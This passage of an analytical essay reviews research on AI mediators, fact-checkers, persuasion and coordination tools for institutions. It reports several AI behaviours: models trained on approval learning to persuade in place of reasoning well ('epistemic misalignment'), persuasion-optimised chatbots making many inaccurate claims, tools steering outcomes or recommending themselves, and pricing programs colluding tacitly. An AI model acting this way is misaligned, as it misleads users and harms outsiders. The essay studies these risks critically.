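3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election.
4. The members see the leading drafts and rank them, then privately criticise the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those.
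6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and could earn a large bonus for writing statements that the others liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. In three other sets of groups, between 64% and 68% preferred the revised statement to the original. Members' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

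The human mediators did not get a round of criticism, so the 56% comes from comparing first drafts only. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. More importantly, the experiment measured approval and agreement. It could not test whether the groups reached wiser conclusions, because there is no agreed correct answer on the voting age.

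A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), discusses what fairness would require. The simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement, and its designers can choose how to count the votes. They could weight all votes equally or give the minority's votes extra weight, and either choice favours some participants over others. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's deeper objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On this view, people deliberate to think and speak for themselves, and they need not aim to agree.

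Experimenters can test a group's accuracy by giving it a problem with a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Everyone in a group saw four facts about each candidate, and each member privately held two more. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator that did not know the answer followed the chat. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be settling too early.

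Without help, 32.6% of the groups chose correctly, compared with 56.5% of those with the facilitator, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. This is the most direct evidence here that a tool can improve its users' judgement, because the facilitator had no answer to give them. But the researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgement. When the facilitator addressed the whole group, members revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without help), which suggests that at least some of the gain came from better judgement.

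Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people worked in groups of three to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus and measurably steered the outcome, yet participants consistently preferred having it. A developer who judged the tool by customer satisfaction would therefore have concluded that it worked.

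AI tools don't inevitably steer people's opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes groups whose members reflected on a policy question with an AI before discussing it together. Their opinions converged more than those of other groups, but did not shift more overall.

All these participants were strangers with little at stake, while members of a cabinet or company board have careers and rivals to think about. Tessler and colleagues mention an example of what evidence about institutions might look like. Patients, doctors and experts in the United States took part in public consultations on how to allocate kidneys for transplant, and the resulting rules led to better health and a fairer distribution of organs. The process took 20 years. An AI mediator can draft a statement in seconds, but testing its value to an institution would require tracking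 the results of the decision, as in the kidney case.

### Fact-checking

An AI fact checker is also hard to test, even though a claim is either true or false, because researchers score it against the verdicts of professional fact checkers, who often disagree with each other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied the replies of Grok, the chatbot that X users can ask about any post. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact checkers 54.5% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites later figures, from 188 posts, of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the humans. By this measure even a very good chatbot can hardly score much above 60%.

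*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured how questioning a chatbot about political headlines affected readers' trust in them. In the study, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, questioned the chatbot about each one, and rated it again. Half of the headlines were false. One version of the chatbot used left-leaning news sources and a left-leaning persona, and the other used right-leaning sources and a right-leaning persona. The left-leaning bot failed to give the correct verdict on 9% to 12% of headlines, and the right-leaning bot on 9% to 20%. The bots would probably fail more often on other headlines, because the researchers took the false ones from fact-checking websites and told the bots to consult such websites, where the answer was often available.

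| Headline | Bot's verdict | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | +0.93 to +1.09 |
| True | Wrong | −0.96 to −1.02 |
| False | Correct | −0.78 to −0.85 |
| False | Wrong | +0.27 to +0.45 |

Correct verdicts moved both liberals' and conservatives' judgements in the right direction, even when the bot's politics differed from the reader's. The bot's politics made a small difference only for true headlines unwelcome to the reader. But a wrong verdict on a true headline worsened readers' judgements as much as a correct one improved them. Readers' judgements improved on average because the bot was usually right. There is little sign that readers could tell when it was wrong, though they resisted somewhat more when it rated a false headline true.

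When people could choose their bot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. In a survey experiment with 1,592 people, Renault and his co-authors found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from its competitor Perplexity.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI writer on X itself. Over three months, it published 1,614 Community Notes, X's reader-approved corrections. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

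Readers who gave a note an unfavourable or lukewarm rating could say what was wrong with it. Although the AI notes were more popular than the human notes, these readers called them incorrect about equally often (24.0% against 22.6%). They called AI notes biased less often, but were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because it had corrected a joke.

### Questions without an answer key

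The difference between being popular and being accurate matters most for moral and conceptual reasoning, where no event or reference work will settle who was right. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the danger that a powerful tool steers its users away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen even if the tool has no hostile aims and its developers sincerely believe it is improving.

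Training on approval could produce such a tool. Suppose that a model writes two answers to an ethical question, a person picks the more helpful one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. If the question is easy, she notices a bad argument and rejects it, so training improves the reasoning. But if the question is too hard for her to see the flaw, she chooses the answer that is clearer, more confident or closer to what she already thinks. After thousands of these choices, the model has learned to persuade. Its approval ratings rise throughout, so the developer sees what looks like steady progress.

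Forethought thinks the consequences could be extreme. People might hand the future to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreat ones that are. Using a second AI as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because that AI may also have subtle errors, which training would then pass on. Forethought suggests looking for training methods that people have some independent reason to trust, and studying how existing tools fail, but admits it has no clear picture of a solution.

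One way to test a tool without an answer key is to compare it with a process that people already trust. In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen citizens give their opinions before and after a structured discussion of an issue. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the changes in opinion from such polls, on 65 policy questions, with the changes after people talk to an AI. Across 4,088 conversations the two sets of changes were related, which is mildly reassuring. However, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and there was no evidence that the AI conversations did.

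Another partial test would be to plant errors in ethical arguments and see whether people find more of them with the tool than without it. This would measure users' reasoning even if nobody knows the right conclusion, but it would miss errors the experimenters cannot recognise themselves.

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Qureshi hopes for greater agreement. That would be welcome, but it is a poor test of a tool for moral progress, because a system that was merely very persuasive would also produce it.

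## Getting a tool adopted without causing harm

An accurate tool doesn't help an institution if nobody there uses it. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests that some people help key institutions fit the tools into their existing decision making and teach staff to use them. This advice is only one item in Qureshi's list of ways to help, though it may be the harder part of the job.

### From pilot to decision

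In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut mention a "long list of cautionary tales" about ambitious epistemic projects that achieved very few of their aims. They think the biggest challenge is plausibly getting tools to people and persuading people to use them. They leave the details for a later post, so this is their judgement as people who work in the field, not a count of successes and failures. They also think some earlier systems failed to spread because the systems forced users to reason rigidly, for example by putting an explicit probability on everything.

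Their remedy is to build tools that most people never open directly. The software would trace where claims come from and what others have said against them, then pass the results to services people already use, such as encyclopedias, chatbots and the notes on social media posts. In a ministry, the equivalent would be a forecast in the briefing the minister already reads.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would start by working on such bottlenecks, in this case by asking how to make the trials faster.

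If they are right, Qureshi's premise that AGI could compress a century of progress into a decade looks less likely, so there may be more time. But having a tool six months early doesn't help if the institution needs three years to approve it, so someone who shortens the approval may achieve more than someone who improves the tool. The delays also won't affect everyone equally, because a ministry has procurement rules and security reviews that a small group with bad intentions doesn't.

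There seems to be no documented case of a government or international body making a different decision because of one of these tools, though some have been piloted. The British charity Nesta has built Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence on policies from around the world. Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, reports that officials tried it for several weeks on live policy questions, and that the programme had reached 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. Nesta collected usage data, messages and short interviews, which can show whether officials found the tool useful. To learn whether it changed a policy, someone would have to record what the officials intended to recommend before they used it.

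Perhaps few departments keep such records. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a Freedom of Information request showed Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to check what AI tells them. A ministry that doesn't know which documents AI contributed to can't later check whether those documents were better or worse than the others.

### The misuse objection

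Better forecasts and negotiations help people reach their goals, including goals that hurt others. Qureshi herself warns that a group with tools its rivals lack could gain an unfair strategic advantage and, in an extreme case, seize power. She replies that genuinely malicious actors are uncommon. In her view, most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, don't foresee the consequences or miss a solution that would have been better for everyone. Tools that correct these failures should therefore prevent more harm than they cause. She acknowledges that this won't be true of every tool and advises builders to get help judging the risks of theirs.

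Fearon's work on war supports her argument. Suppose that two states dispute a territory worth 100, that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the weaker 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Fearon gives two reasons why they may still fail to agree on one. Each side has a motive to misrepresent its strength and resolve, and a state that expects to be stronger in ten years can't convincingly promise not to demand more then.

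An AI intermediary that both sides trusted with their secrets could reduce the first problem. Monitoring would help less with the second, because it reveals a breach without punishing anyone for it. Fearon's argument also concerns rational leaders, while *The puzzle of war* adds irrationality and "unreasonable" preferences to the causes. A better forecast would not correct a leader's preference for conquest for its own sake.

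Qureshi also draws support from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that people have less reason to fight over shares when they expect enormous growth. He assumes that each doubling of someone's resources is worth about the same to them. Suppose two actors each hold half of everything, and one considers grabbing 90% instead of sharing equally. If the attempt fails, that actor keeps only what it has today.

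| Growth in total resources | Holdings after sharing equally | Holdings after a successful grab | Risk of failure at which the grab stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times today's | 2.7 times today's | 59% |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 times today's | 1,800 times today's | 8% |

The last column is an illustration added to Drexler's example, but it shows why abundance could make people cautious. But they have to believe in the abundance beforehand, and the profile calls for the tools to be in use before the AI that would produce that abundance. Drexler also accepts that some people want power over others, which growth doesn't satisfy, so his argument is weakest for someone planning a coup.

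That is a serious gap, because rare misuse can outweigh common benefits. Suppose 1,000 uses of a tool each benefit society by 1, and one more use contributes to a disaster that harms it by 5,000. Fewer than one use in a thousand is harmful, yet society loses 4,000 overall. Qureshi's estimate of how many people are malicious can't settle the question without an estimate of how much damage the worst of them could do.

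People can also do harm without malice or error. A company that pollutes a river may know what it is putting into the water and profit from it. In a footnote, Qureshi attributes polluted rivers to failures of fact-checking, prediction or negotiation, but the failure may be that the people downstream can't organise to stop the company. A coordination tool helps if those people have it, but if only polluting companies have it, they can use it to resist regulation together.

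### When an agreement harms outsiders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains the general problem in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), which Qureshi cites. He argues that more coordination can make things worse if it helps one group act together against everyone else, even though a world in which everyone coordinates is much better than one in which nobody does. His examples include bribery, vote-selling and price-fixing.

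Suppose three firms use an AI negotiation tool to agree on higher prices. Each firm gains 5, and their customers lose a total of 20. The tool's users gain 15, but society loses 5, because some customers stop buying things they would have bought at the old price. The firms don't wish anyone harm and haven't made a mistake, and all three would recommend the tool.

AI could be especially useful to such a cartel. Buterin lists several obstacles that cartels usually face: the members may demand so many concessions that the talks collapse, and each has to worry that another member or an employee will report the scheme. A negotiation tool makes the talks easier. A verification tool lets the members check on each other, which *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists among the conditions for stable collusion.

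Regulators rely heavily on informers to uncover cartels. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. If AI delegates do the negotiating, fewer employees will know enough to report a cartel. Firms may not even need to agree to fix prices. Idowu and his co-authors describe simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude.

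Prices alone rarely show whether sellers are colluding. In Buterin's example, independent sellers would charge between $5 and $10 and colluding sellers between $8 and $13, so a price of $8.75 could come from either.

Forethought proposes developing "defense-favoured" coordination tools, choosing designs that help society protect itself and avoiding those that would mostly help a few people exploit it. Its researchers consider a general push for coordination technology risky. They see little potential for misuse in tools that openly facilitate group decisions, or in a widely available tool that shows how someone could abuse an organisation's rules. They worry most about confidential tools, which could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. Coup plotters have to find allies without alerting anyone loyal to the government, and a discreet AI matchmaking tool could do that for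 them.

The researchers still want to proceed, partly because they expect others to build these tools anyway, with less care, and partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against abuse. But they admit they don't yet know which designs are best. A builder who calls a tool "defense-favoured" still has to show that the term fits.

Tools that make promises binding would address Fearon's second cause of war, but Forethought warns that they could also start a race to extort. A threat to do something ruinous is usually unconvincing because the person making it would suffer too. But if software guarantees that the threat will be carried out, the victim has to take it seriously, and everyone has a reason to issue threats before their rivals do. Humanity might also bind itself to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well. Putting an expiry date on a promise would reduce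 this danger but make the promise less reassuring to the other side.

### Who gets the tools

Powerful actors usually get the best technology first, so Qureshi's main safeguard against a power grab is for builders to make the tools widely available and equip key institutions with them. This is meant to keep any single group from gaining a dangerous advantage. She expects it to take dedicated effort.

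Wide access also gives the tools to cartels and extortionists. Whether wide access helps depends on how the tool does harm. If a bank profits from forecasts that its customers lack, giving the customers the same forecasts removes most of its advantage. But giving everyone a tool for secret agreements doesn't protect people left out of them, and giving everyone a tool for binding threats may only produce more threats. So there is a good case for distributing forecasts and fact checks as widely as possible, but a much weaker one for distributing confidential bargaining tools that widely.

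Who gets a tool first also matters. Forethought expects businesses to adopt negotiation tools sooner than governments and diplomats, because businesses can make money from them. Tools that need a lot of computing power would also favour the rich. In the price-fixing example, the three firms would then have the tool before the competition authority had a comparable one. Authorities already use statistical tests to look for suspicious patterns in bids and prices, and machine learning can improve these tests even when only some of the bidders are colluding. Someone worried about misuse could work on those tests before building a better negotiation tool.

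The gap in access to forecasting tools looks small for now, since Alexander puts general chatbots only about six months behind the specialised systems. But a few companies and governments control the models these tools run on. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. A foreign ministry that had built its forecasting on one of those models would have lost access to it the same day. An institution that depends on such a tool needs a second model from another supplier, or one it can run itself.

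### Persuasion and accuracy

The profile says little about manipulation, except that fact checkers seem much safer to build than tools that use persuasion. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because a chatbot that explains the facts can also be very persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. They also used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy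 of 466,769 claims the models made, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact checkers.

Talking with the model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one percentage point. The most effective instruction, to give plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

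Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when told to concentrate on facts. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions:

| | Average | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
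| Change among people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

This works out at between six and seven inaccurate claims in a conversation, compared with about one on average. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and they get more of them wrong when they make more. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people.

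Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot use that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, and made the open models slightly less accurate. Even honest developers could produce the same effects by accident if they train on users' approval, but researchers could measure this case of epistemic misalignment because the claims can be checked.

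The participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would otherwise choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. This doubt is less reassuring for a decision-making tool, because its users come with questions and want detailed answers. The models are also old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

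### Trust and dependence

A tool can do lasting damage without persuading anyone of a falsehood. Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for undeserved trust that sustains itself. People adopt a tool because they trust it, and others trust it because so many people use it. If users ask the tool which sources are reliable, it may recommend itself and disparage its rivals, especially if its owner profits from that. Forethought thinks trust lock-in is more likely to happen because a mediocre product arrives first than because the owner has a political agenda.

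This seems to conflict with the advice to get tools into use early. Forethought isn't convinced it does, because some tool will be first in any case. If everyone who worries about undeserved trust waits, that tool will come from people who worry less.

Dependence is a separate danger, even with good tools. People who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to reason critically, which would also make them worse at noticing when the tool is wrong. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that forecasting is often valuable in itself. A scenario exercise makes experts and decision makers think through an uncertain future together. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors suggests that participating in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A minister who receives a probability from a machine gets none of these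 benefits, even if it is accurate. Having officials write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's would partly remedy this.

Forethought proposes three safeguards against misplaced trust:

- **Open audits** would let outsiders inspect how a tool reaches its answers and measure how it behaves, so that people could settle disputes about its reliability with evidence.
- **Public evaluation** would show users how competing tools perform.
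- **Builders with suitable incentives** would be organisations that don't depend on engagement, profit or political influence, because a developer's interests affect thousands of small design choices. It may be hard to find ones that also have enough money.

Audits reassure only people who trust the auditor. He and colleagues found that most liberals and most conservatives choose a chatbot that shares their politics, and they may choose auditors the same way. Goldhaber and Sourbut's design could help because it keeps the shared record of claims and sources separate from the judgement of which ones to believe. Users who stopped trusting one judge could switch to another without losing the record.

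### Signs of failure

A builder would have to look beyond sales figures to detect most of these problems, because a cartel, a misled reader and a dependent official may all be satisfied customers.

| Failure | What the builder might notice |
|---|---|
| Institutions don't really adopt the tool | Use falls once the training ends, or officials consult the tool only after they have drafted their advice |
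| Users gain at outsiders' expense | Prices rise after firms start using the tool, but not in similar markets where firms don't use it |
| Extortion or premature lock-in | Users ask for automatic punishments, or for terms that nobody can later change |
| Unequal access | Companies buy the tool long before the bodies that regulate them |
| Manipulation | Users become more confident but no more accurate on questions with known answers |
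| Trust lock-in | Users stay even when a rival does clearly better in public tests |
| Dependence | Users perform worse without the tool than they did before they first had it |

A further problem is that the builder of a confidential tool has promised not to read users' agreements, and so can't check them for harm. The builder could watch for changes in prices, as competition authorities do, but would learn of the harm only after it had begun. It would be safer to decide before launch who may use the tool and what kinds of agreement it will handle.
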